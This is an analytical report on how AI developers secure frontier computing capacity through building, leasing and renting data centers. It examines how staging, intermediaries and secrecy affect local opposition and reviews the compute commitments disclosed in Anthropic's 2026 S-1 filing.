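# How AI developers obtain frontier computing capacity, and how the arrangements affect public opposition

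## What access to frontier compute involves

Frontier compute is the chips, power and buildings needed to train or run the most capable AI models at scale. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, own relatively little of it. In 2026 both mostly used capacity rented from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The Indian Express reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have the cash and credit history to buy chips and build data centers, while younger companies have to rely on others. The land, building and chips behind a chatbot may therefore belong to three different firms, and people living next to the site may have heard of only one of them.

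New data centers also need approval from local and state bodies, and many Americans no longer welcome them. Gulf News' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* presents the companies' promises of jobs and energy investment as a response to growing hostility.

### Training, inference and the size of sites

AI developers use compute for training, in which a model learns patterns from data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers requests. A recent frontier training run takes around 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Developers spread the work over hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, called GPUs, to finish in reasonable time. The final training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.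 Companies use many times as much compute on experiments, failed attempts and models they never release as on final training runs.

The chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to put them side by side on one fast network. A report by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov, listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, outlines how a 10-gigawatt training run could be spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but they expect developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

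The energy used for inference depends on the number of requests and how much energy each one takes. By Ostrovsky's figures, a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. But ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users by June 2026, and AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more energy per request than a chatbot. Separate requests can run in separate places, so inference depends less on any single giant site. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic began to consider sites of 200 megawatts (MW), less than it originally wanted, and later sites as small as 50 MW, because smaller sites were quicker to get.

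OpenAI used 0.2 gigawatts (GW), or 200 megawatts, of compute at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Two people with knowledge of Anthropic's plans told The Indian Express that the company would have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027.

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest known AI data center, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Epoch AI lists its IT power, the electrical capacity for the computing equipment alone, at 1,246 MW. Cooling and other overhead typically add 20 to 50 percent, and average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity. The average US residential customer bought 10,791 kilowatt-hours in 2022, a steady draw of about 1.2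 kilowatts, according to *How much electricity does an American home use?* (2024) by EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. By these figures, Colossus 2 uses as much electricity as about 0.7 to 1.2 million households.

The true uncertainty is wider than that range. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 percent of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That ranking, from early November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW and put an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first at 1,037 MW. I would not rely on the order of the top two, but I am much more confident that both are around a gigawatt.

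### Who does what at one site

Seven roles are worth keeping apart:

- The landowner holds the ground.
- The site developer assembles land, power and permits and gets the building put up.
- The power supplier is a utility, a separate generating company or the site's own plant.
- The building owner collects the rent, and may be an investment fund.
- The chip owner pays for the servers.
- The cloud operator runs the servers and sells computing time on them.
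- The AI developer trains or runs its models there.

In Abilene, Texas, a different company fills nearly every role. Lancium owns the campus. Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, announced in October 2024 that it would design, build and operate the first two buildings, with the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure as sponsors (Crusoe, 2024). *Neoclouds*, from the newsletter measuredai, reports that Crusoe kept 7.7 percent of the joint venture and sold the rest to Blue Owl's real-estate arm. Oracle holds a 15-year lease, supplies the chips and runs the cloud service that OpenAI uses. Power comes from an on-site gas plant and the grid.

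In its announcement, Crusoe described the tenant only as "a Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" and did not mention OpenAI. A hyperscaler is one of the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, noted that earlier reports had identified the tenant as Oracle.

Some chains include a neocloud, a younger cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, often in buildings it leases. In Ward County, Texas, the neocloud Nscale leases a former bitcoin mine from Ionic Digital, and Microsoft buys the computing service. The chipmaker Nvidia guarantees part of the rent. SpaceXAI, by contrast, does most of the jobs itself at Colossus 2, and has its own power supply there. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* estimates the site's generation at about 1,300 MW, mostly from gas turbines and batteries, and finds grid power only at the older Colossus 1 nearby.

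### Three ways to get capacity

An AI developer can build its own data center. Meta, for example, broke ground on a 1 GW, $10 billion data center in Lebanon, Indiana. The company told Paul (*Meta begins construction of $10 billion Indiana data center*) that it had agreements with local utilities and would cover the full investment at the outset.

An AI developer can lease a data center. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement for about 8 GW of IT power at PORTS-Pike, a campus in Pike County, Ohio, partly on the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years.

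A developer can also rent chips by contract. These contracts are often take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for reserved capacity even if it doesn't use it. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), Anthropic signed in May 2026 for all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a 340 MW site that had been running since 2024. SpaceXAI still owns the chips.

Leasing and renting are both third-party hosting: the AI work runs in a data center that another company owns or operates.

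| Route | Who owns the building | Who owns the chips | Who usually applies for site permits | Whose name the public usually sees first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | The AI developer or its parent company | The same company | The same company, sometimes through a shell company | The AI developer's, unless a shell company stands in front |
| Lease a building | A site developer or an investor | The tenant, which may be a cloud company | The site developer | The site developer's |
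| Rent chips by contract | The cloud company or its landlord | The cloud company | The cloud company or its landlord | The cloud company's or the landlord's |

(A shell company holds land or files applications without showing who stands behind it.)

Real deals do not fit neatly into the table's rows. Anthropic now helps design data centers that other companies will build and operate, and buys chips and cooling equipment for them directly. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has also asked some site developers about their permits and grid connections. A tenant can choose among sites based on how far their applications have progressed, even if it is not named on any of them.

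### Staged capacity, political visibility and friction

Much of this happens before anyone knows who will use a site. Staged capacity is land, a grid connection, a power supply, buildings or chips that somebody secures before the user's need is fixed or the user is named. A small example is Project Clay, a 60 MW data center in Hunt County, Texas. Giga Energy broke ground there in July 2026 and announced a lease in November, according to CNA's *Giga Energy signs $1 billion lease for Texas AI data center*. Even then, the tenant was described only as an "AI cloud provider", according to BIC Magazine's *Giga Energy approves $1B lease on a 60MW Texas AI data center*, and whoever buys computing time from that provider is even harder to identify.

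The company expected to use a site can also change. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), OpenAI planned to expand at Abilene to 2.1 GW but moved the added capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took up the adjacent 900 MW with Crusoe. Stargate is the $500 billion building program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Its seven US sites all serve OpenAI, but their developers are other companies, including Crusoe in Abilene, Vantage in Wisconsin, STACK Infrastructure in New Mexico and Related Digital in Michigan.

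Political visibility means how much voters, officials and other governments know about a site, its user and its effects, and when they learn it. Neighbors may know the size of a building without knowing who its tenant is or how much water it will use. At PORTS-Pike, the user is public while permits and environmental reviews are still outstanding, but OpenAI says it will report the expected water use only once the site design is final.

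Friction is the delay, cost, conditions, refusal or loss of trust that political or social opposition causes. A clear example is the ban on future data centers in Lordstown, Ohio, where Stargate has a site. Officials elsewhere have used moratoriums, which temporarily stop applications from being accepted or approved. Friction also includes the money companies spend in advance to prevent protests. At least six of the seven Stargate sites will use closed-loop cooling, which does not evaporate water. Epoch AI interprets this as a response to public concern about water, and expects such design choices to make the sites more expensive.

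### Whose consent a project needs

The list varies by state and site, but a large US project usually has to satisfy most of the following parties, who learn about it at different times.

- The electric utility tends to hear first, since land is of little use to a site developer until it knows whether the grid can carry the load. The request may put the project in an interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for permission to connect.
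- The local zoning body, typically a planning commission and then a city council or county board, learns of the project formally when someone applies to rezone land or submits a site plan. Individual officials may know earlier, sometimes under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that bars them from revealing what they have learned.
- The state utility regulator comes in when the utility seeks approval for a special contract, a power plant or a new line. By then the utility and its customer have often settled the main terms. Outsiders can bring a case too: the environmental law group Earthjustice asked utility regulators to investigate the financing of Meta's Louisiana data center, because it feared that households would end up paying for the build-out.
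- The air agency gets an application when the site developer knows which turbines or backup generators it wants. That can be late. For the next 14 buildings at New Carlisle, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) takes the power capacity from an air permit filing of May 2026, three months after satellite images had shown the outlines of their site. At Colossus 1 the gas-turbine permit dates from July 2025, some ten months after the data center began operating, and the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed it.
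- Water agencies and the local water utility need to know how the site will cool its chips, and how much water it will draw and discharge. Firm figures have to wait for the cooling design.

A company has some choice over which utilities and agencies it must deal with. At least three Stargate sites will burn gas on site to avoid long waits for a grid connection, so they will depend less on the utility and more on the air agency. For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

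These reviews cover land use, electrical load, emissions and water. An application usually doesn't have to name the company whose models will run at the site, so if the site is leased or rented, the public may not learn the company's name from the permit process.

These arrangements could remove opposition, postpone it, move it elsewhere or increase it. They remove it if people still do not object after learning the full facts, or if there was less to object to in the first place, as when a tenant takes over chips that are already running. If they only postpone opposition, it should appear after the lease, the permit or the tenant becomes public. Opposition moves when residents fight the landlord or the utility instead of the AI developer, or when the project goes to another county, state or country. It increases if people who might have accepted a data center turn against it because someone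 hid it from them. A quiet approval vote is consistent with all four outcomes, so telling them apart requires evidence from well after the vote.

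## Why staging, renting and secrecy might lower or raise opposition

Most of the relevant theory comes from older disputes over landfills, nuclear waste and wind farms, and from laboratory experiments on blame. Some of it gives companies good reason to secure sites early, rent from others and say little. But there is also good reason to think that these practices create opponents who would otherwise not have got involved.

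### Commitments that are hard to undo

A landowner who has signed a lease, a utility that has ordered equipment and a county that expects new tax revenue all lose something if a project is cancelled. The more of these commitments a site developer collects before the public debate begins, the harder it is for officials to refuse the project.

Elmallah and Rand (2022), in *After the leases are signed, it's a done deal*, reconstructed the planning of two wind farms, Blue Creek in Ohio and Bent Tree in Minnesota. Both developers negotiated privately with landowners before applying for a state permit. The title quotes an official at Blue Creek. Only 25 percent of surveyed neighbors at Bent Tree had heard of the wind farm by the time it was announced, compared with 73 percent at Blue Creek, where the developer held a public meeting before applying. Both projects won approval, but the study includes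 no refused project for comparison, and only 18 people at Bent Tree answered the survey. The study is therefore better evidence of how leasing land early shuts people out than of whether it helps projects win approval.

Sunk investment can also weaken a company's bargaining position, as Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies and their host governments. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarizes his model, the obsolescing bargain. The company gets good terms at first, but once it has invested, it can't easily withdraw its assets, so the government can ask for more. An American county has weaker tools than a national government, but counties, states and utility regulators can still change taxes, water charges or electricity rates. A company can truck its servers away, but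 not the building or the grid connection. A tenant on a short contract therefore leaves most of this risk with the owner.

Another weakness of staging is that nobody can yet say what the capacity is for. *Changing perspectives on the facility siting process*, by the MIT planning scholars Laws and Susskind (1991), argues that a siting process will probably fail unless people first agree that they need the facility. It also recommends that sponsors say who will benefit. A developer that reserves 500 MW for an unknown customer can't show the need or name the beneficiaries, and neighbors may reasonably suspect speculation. Need is hard to show even with a named customer, because most users of an AI model live somewhere else, whereas people who live near a landfill produce some of the waste. *What's in It for Me* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) reports that swing voters in an online focus group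 expected somebody else to benefit from data centers.

### A host between the AI developer and the residents

When an AI developer rents capacity, another company faces the planning commission. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people can pass on blame this way. They put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points. Player A could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair one that gave A and B nine points each and the other two players one each. A could also let B choose. One of the two players who stood to lose could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

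When A chose the unfair split, A received 4.27 punishment points on average. When A let B decide and B chose the unfair split, A received only 1.31 and B received 3.96. The pattern held in a ten-round version, so the losers did not learn to blame A with experience. Fear of punishment was also a strong motive for delegating, since 56 percent of As delegated when somebody could punish them, compared with 17 percent when nobody could. Coffman (2011) found in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* that even a completely passive intermediary reduced the punishment.

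But most of the blame in Zurich had shifted from A to B. The points for A and B added up to 5.02 when A chose the unfair split and 5.27 when B did. If residents behave like the students, they will direct their anger at the host company, and the total will stay about the same. That protects the AI developer's reputation, but the developer still can't get the capacity if a county turns down the host's building.

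Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a simple measure that divides responsibility among the players in proportion to how much each one's action raised the probability of the unfair outcome. For data centers, the result varies greatly between deals. In an invented example, residents give a site a 20 percent chance of going ahead before it has a tenant and an 80 percent chance after an AI developer signs, and the host then builds it. The tenant raised the probability by 60 percentage points and the host by the remaining 20, so the tenant bears three quarters of the responsibility even though it never applied for a permit.

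At Colossus 1, by contrast, the chips were already running when Anthropic rented them, so Anthropic played no part in getting the site built. Renting an existing site also avoids announcing a new one, which is when siting becomes "us versus them", as Laws and Susskind put it. This is probably the best argument that renting can reduce opposition. But a host that rents out its chips may build a new site to replace them, and opposition could then appear there.

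The students in Zurich always knew what A had done, but residents often do not know that there is a tenant, which may spare the tenant even more blame until somebody finds out. A go-between can also increase blame. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson announce how much money the other players would get. When there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair amount, because of the way the spokespersons delivered the news. A site developer presenting a project for a client it is not allowed to name is in a similar position to the spokesperson.

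Divided ownership also makes promises harder to enforce. Laws and Susskind recommend agreements that settle in advance what will happen after an accident or a change in safety standards, and when a facility must shut down. If several companies share a site, residents may not know which of them must sign. Residents who trust none of the companies may demand stricter conditions from whichever one approaches them.

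### Finding out late

Opponents need time to read an application, find a lawyer and persuade their neighbors. If they first hear of a project a week before the vote, they may not manage any of this. *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026) reports that some developers have filed the same proposal in several Georgia municipalities at once, to find the fastest approval or the most generous incentives. Opponents then have to organize in each one.

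Planners call the general approach "decide-announce-defend". A small group of experts settles on a site and a technology, announces the result and defends it against objections. Laws and Susskind write that officials like it because opening the decision earlier would look like admitting that politics matters more than technical merit. But after the announcement everyone prepares for a lawsuit, and people who would benefit from the facility often side with its opponents if they find claims of unfairness believable. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) lists efforts to limit local involvement among the causes of opposition to energy projects.

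As an alternative, Laws and Susskind propose the Facility Siting Credo, a set of guidelines from a workshop that MIT and the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School held in 1989 and 1990. US communities had by then become hostile enough to produce labels such as NIMBY, "not in my backyard", according to The Regulatory Review's *Howard Kunreuther and the Facility Siting Credo* (2024). Under the Credo, developers should consult everyone affected before the key decisions, let communities volunteer, and leave the host community better off. They should also expect consensus to take time, but compare that time with the months they would otherwise spend in court.

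Kunreuther, Fitzgerald and Aarts (1993), in *Siting Noxious Facilities*, tested the Credo with questionnaires from people involved in 29 waste-facility cases in the United States and Canada. Trust between the developer and the community was important to success, as was the community's belief that the facility met its needs. However, people who know how a dispute ended may remember more trust in the cases that went well.

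### How much the process matters

It is harder to say how much of the opposition is about process. In *Fair siting procedures*, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1996) studied why people in Switzerland opposed nuclear waste repositories near their home towns. People's willingness to accept one depended largely on the expected economic effects and the perceived risk, but rules they considered fair also increased it. *Reconsidering barriers to wind power projects*, based on 1,705 responses from people living within 8 km of US wind farms, links an open and transparent developer to a more positive attitude, even after accounting for the look and sound of the turbines. The effect could also run the other way, since people who like a wind farm may think better of its developer.

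Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, are much more skeptical. They agree that people value fair procedures, but argue that people accept a decision mainly because they like the outcome, and that democratic governments can gain little by improving the procedure. If they are right, disclosing an unpopular data center early mostly gives its opponents more time to organize.

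Both sides may be partly right. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) cites research in which fair outcomes mattered more to people's satisfaction with a decision, while fair procedures mattered more to their opinion of the institution that made it. A resident could oppose a data center because of its gas turbines and lose faith in the county board because it signed an NDA. Much of the damage from secrecy would then appear later, in the next election or when the next project applies for approval.

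Local officials are especially exposed if they cannot check what a developer tells them. At both wind farms that Elmallah and Rand studied, officials said their key source of information was the developer they were negotiating with. Secrecy is also easy to campaign against. Suhail Tayeb of New York University argues in Commercial Observer's *Secrecy Is Killing Data Center Deals* that people can see that a company hid something without understanding megawatts or cooling systems. He gives no data, but secrecy is at least a common complaint. It belongs to the second-largest group of arguments against data centers that *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) found on Reddit.

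Data centers may not follow the pattern of landfills or nuclear waste. Their developers can choose among many counties, and local governments may compete for the tax revenue as they do for factories. People often fear higher bills and water use, which a company can pay to partly prevent. An AI company also has more to lose from a few months' delay than most landfill operators do, so the slow consultation that the Credo recommends is more expensive for it.

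### Predictions that evidence could test

| Idea | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Early commitments lock a project in | Officials rarely refuse projects whose developers already have land and power | Refusals stay common, or new demands arrive after construction |
| A host absorbs the blame | Protests stay aimed at the host after the tenant's name comes out | Protests turn on the tenant once people know its name |
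| Running sites need fewer approvals | A new tenant brings no new dispute | Disputes follow over expansion, turbines or the host's next site |
| People who learn late cannot organize | Opposition is still low a year or more after disclosure | Lawsuits, recalls or bans follow disclosure |
| People judge the process | Similar projects meet less opposition where developers disclosed early | Opposition depends on bills, water and noise, whatever the timing |
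| Late discovery discredits officials | Officials who kept a secret lose votes, or face more resistance to the next project | Voters treat them like officials who were open |
| Nobody is answerable at a site with many owners | Residents demand more conditions there than at a site with one owner | The number of owners makes no difference |
| Unused capacity looks speculative | Projects without a named user meet more opposition | Naming the user changes nothing or makes matters worse |

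A simple comparison of secret and open projects could easily mislead. Companies may hide mainly the projects they expect people to dislike, which would make secrecy appear to cause more opposition than it does. Projects that stay secret also produce no news stories, so researchers will miss some of the cases in which secrecy worked.

### An invented example: disclose early or keep quiet

This example uses invented numbers. A data center is worth $2 billion to its developer if it wins approval on time. Each month of delay costs $100 million, and a refusal leaves the developer with nothing.

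- With early disclosure, the developer expects four months' delay and a 10 percent chance of refusal. The expected value is 0.9 × (2,000 − 400) = $1,440 million.
- If the developer keeps the project secret and the secret holds, there is no delay and still a 10 percent chance of refusal. The expected value is 0.9 × 2,000 = $1,800 million.
- If the secret comes out, the developer faces 12 months' delay and a 40 percent chance of refusal. The expected value is 0.6 × (2,000 − 1,200) = $480 million.

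If *p* is the chance of discovery, secrecy is worth 1,800 − 1,320*p*. It becomes the worse choice once *p* passes 360/1,320, or about 27 percent. A secret that many people share can easily pass that threshold. If eleven people know, and each has an independent 3 percent chance of revealing it, the chance of discovery is 28 percent.

The threshold moves a lot with the assumptions (values in millions of dollars):

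| Assumption changed | Early disclosure | Secret holds | Secret fails | Secrecy is worse above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,440 | 1,800 | 480 | 27% |
| Early disclosure costs 2 months | 1,620 | 1,800 | 480 | 14% |
| Early disclosure costs 8 months | 1,080 | 1,800 | 480 | 55% |
| Early disclosure brings a 20% chance of refusal | 1,280 | 1,800 | 480 | 39% |
| Discovery brings only 6 months' delay and a 20% chance of refusal | 1,440 | 1,800 | 1,120 | 53% |
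| Each month of delay costs $150 million | 1,260 | 1,800 | 120 | 32% |
| Early disclosure does as much harm as discovery | 480 | 1,800 | 480 | Never |

The last row is the extreme case of the argument by Esaiasson and colleagues. If people object only to the data center itself, they will fight it just as hard whenever they hear of it, and the developer loses nothing by trying to hide it. Secrecy can backfire only if late discovery itself increases opposition.

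The calculation includes only the developer's money. It leaves out noise, water use, higher bills and residents' lost chance to bargain for better conditions, so a choice that is profitable for the developer can still be bad for the county. It also leaves out later projects. If discovery leads nearby counties to adopt moratoriums that cost other projects $500 million, the threshold falls to about 20 percent. But if those projects belong to competitors, the developer has little reason to count the loss.

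The example also leaves out the risk that a secret comes out after the project is approved. The developer can still face a lawsuit, a new tax or a stricter permit after construction, when it can no longer take its money elsewhere.

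## What contracts and securities filings show about rented capacity

The contract between a data center's host and its tenant determines who loses money if the site opens late or never opens, though the host may take the blame for the data center. Companies rarely publish these contracts, but a company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, describing its main obligations and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26, 2026, and the company amended it on November 2 and 10. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns SpaceXAI, published its own filing in May, so public filings from both the tenant, Anthropic, and the host, SpaceX, cover one of the largest hosting deals.

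### How a hosting contract works

An AI developer has to reserve capacity before it knows how much it will need. Anthropic usually books 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that too little capacity sends customers to competitors, while too much leaves the company with bills that its revenue can't cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible.

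Anthropic now also reserves capacity in stages. Under a program it calls Anthropic Direct, it secures data center space early and delays committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to its S-1, as quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the program as Anthropic setting up its own data centers. But outside partners will secure the real estate and power and manage the buildings, so residents will probably still deal with the partners.

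The host then delivers the capacity in stages, and the tenant's payments rise with delivery. Financing can also depend on delivery. Amazon both hosts Anthropic and invests in it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, identifies a credit facility in Amazon's quarterly report that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute. A late power connection could therefore delay both the host's income and the tenant's financing.

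Some contracts start only if the host first meets certain conditions. The neocloud Nscale has to make its "best efforts" to obtain financing, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to another cloud company, Lambda, ends if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility. In total, about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions like these or are subject to termination rights. Anthropic lists regulatory approvals among the conditions, so if a state agency refuses a permit, Anthropic may owe nothing even though the host has already spent money on the site.

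Once the capacity is running, take-or-pay terms apply to much of it. The newsletter thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage". By contrast, Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's own customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. If demand for Claude fell, a county could have a half-idle data center that Anthropic was still paying for in full.

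The amounts and exit terms vary greatly between suppliers:

| Supplier | Reported commitment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, a chipmaker | About $161 billion | Equipment leases |
| Google | About $121 billion | Most of it due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after a first period |
| Amazon | About $110 billion | Due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
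| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Depends partly on the hosts' financing and buildings |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |

A host seldom has enough cash to build hundreds of megawatts of capacity, so it uses a tenant's signed contract to get a loan, which it repays from the tenant's payments. CoreWeave, a neocloud that went public in March 2025, said in its prospectus that a subsidiary holds the chips and the customer contract and borrows against both. The loan's risk depends on the tenant's credit, and Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Lenders therefore often want a third party to guarantee part of the loan.

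One such guarantee became public on the same day as the S-1. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company to buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover the difference between 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). For example, if $40 billion were outstanding, Broadcom would guarantee $29 billion. If the equipment then sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the financiers would lose the remaining $11 billion. Broadcom's liability could reach about $43 billion.

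Broadcom also lets Anthropic cover some of its quarterly lease payments with up to $42 billion of notes issued to Broadcom. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. If it compounds yearly, $1 billion of rent covered by notes becomes a debt of $1.54 billion after five years at the lower rate and $1.84 billion at the higher one.

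This financing gives banks and chipmakers, like the landowners and utilities discussed earlier, a reason to want the sites finished. But depending on it also puts projects at risk. Anthropic warns in its November amendment that if its hosts lose access to financing, capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". A year's delay from local opposition could have the same effect, because the host pays interest while it waits.

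### The SpaceX agreements

Soon after renting Colossus 1 in May 2026, Anthropic extended the deal to Colossus 2, according to Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal*. SpaceX disclosed on May 20 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity ramped up, and that either party could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The total in the title of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is the monthly price over three years.

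By November the deal had grown to two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and up to $120.5 billion through 2029. At that monthly price, $120.5 billion covers about 39 months, or roughly October 2026 to the end of 2029. The full amount would therefore be paid only if both sides stay in the agreements for more than three years.

Either side could leave much sooner. Neither can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. With 90 days' notice, the first could end in early April and the second by the end of May. Even if Anthropic paid the full $3.1 billion for each of the eight months from October to May, it would spend about $25 billion, a fifth of the headline figure. SpaceX could also end the agreements and take the chips back for its own models.

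Anthropic seems to pay a lot for this flexibility. It bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and wrote that such compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Its computing costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in that quarter. Anthropic does not name the seller. SpaceX reported $5.028 billion of third-quarter revenue, 34.5 percent of its total, from an unnamed "Customer B". Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic, which SpaceX had named in May.

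The filings suggest that a shortage of computing capacity motivated these purchases. Demand for Claude exceeded Anthropic's supply, and Colossus 1 was already running. Nothing in the published terms indicates that Anthropic chose a rented site to avoid a local dispute. The two motives are hard to separate, though, since an existing site is faster to obtain partly because someone else has already dealt with the permits and the neighbors.

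Anthropic says it will replace short-term compute with long-term capacity as it becomes available, and Cape Fear Advisors assumes it will give up the SpaceX contracts first. But that capacity may arrive late. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. He competes with the neoclouds, so he has an interest in saying so. If he is right, Anthropic may need Colossus for longer than it planned. If Anthropic leaves, SpaceX will still own the turbines at the center of the Memphis dispute and will want another use for them.

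### Why the totals for Anthropic differ

Press reports between late September and mid-November put Anthropic's commitments at $475 billion to $901 billion. Most of these figures are consistent because they count different things on different dates. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites Reuters and MarketWatch for two of them.

| Date and source | Total | What it counts |
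|---|---|---|
| September 29, Reuters | At least $518 billion | Expected spending over a decade, from a confidential draft; about 80 percent non-cancellable or payable regardless of use |
| October 26, Kahn | At least $475 billion, or up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases alone, or cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| October 26, Forlini | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028–2031 |
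| October 26, MarketWatch | Up to $807 billion | Firm and potential spending, added together |
| November 2, first amendment | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases through 2045 |
| November 10, second amendment | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

Some of the increase is real, because Anthropic was signing contracts throughout this period. It began making commitments for Anthropic Direct around September 30 and was still adding to the SpaceX deal in October. Its commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion in the first public filing to about $121 billion a week later.

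The rest comes from definitions. Reuters' figure covers ten years, while the amended filings run to 2045, so Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) warns against comparing the two directly. Chip leases make an even bigger difference, as Kahn's two figures show. The $895.4 billion also excludes deals without a fixed dollar amount, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150–175 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Most of that is for Google chips, and seems to be the same $125–150 billion that Forlini includes. If Anthropic went ahead with everything, it would spend more than $1 trillion.

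(Forlini dates the $417 billion to December 31, 2025. This is probably a mistake, since Anthropic's purchase commitments at that date were only $55 billion and it signed several of the largest deals in 2026.)

Of the $900.9 billion, Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

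Conditional or terminable contracts make up $213.8 billion, or about a quarter, of the November 2 total. The share that Anthropic could avoid paying may be larger, because the $213.8 billion seems to exclude the SpaceX payments it could avoid by leaving in spring 2027. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027, which is less than two months of payments at SpaceX's full price.

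Anthropic's contracts weaken the idea that early commitments lock a project in. Some of the commitments in these totals bind Anthropic only if a host obtains a building, loan or permit that it does not yet have, so local and state officials can still block the capacity. The contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are firmer, but they commit Anthropic to a supplier. Public reports of their terms do not tie the money to a particular county, and a cloud company with many sites may be able to meet its obligation elsewhere.

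### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI's contracts are harder to examine. It filed confidentially for an IPO, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that the sale would not take place in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). There is therefore no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's, and the best-known figures come from announcements and press reports in 2025:

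- Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of its Azure cloud services.
- Amazon announced a $38 billion agreement over seven years in November 2025.
- The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI would buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years.

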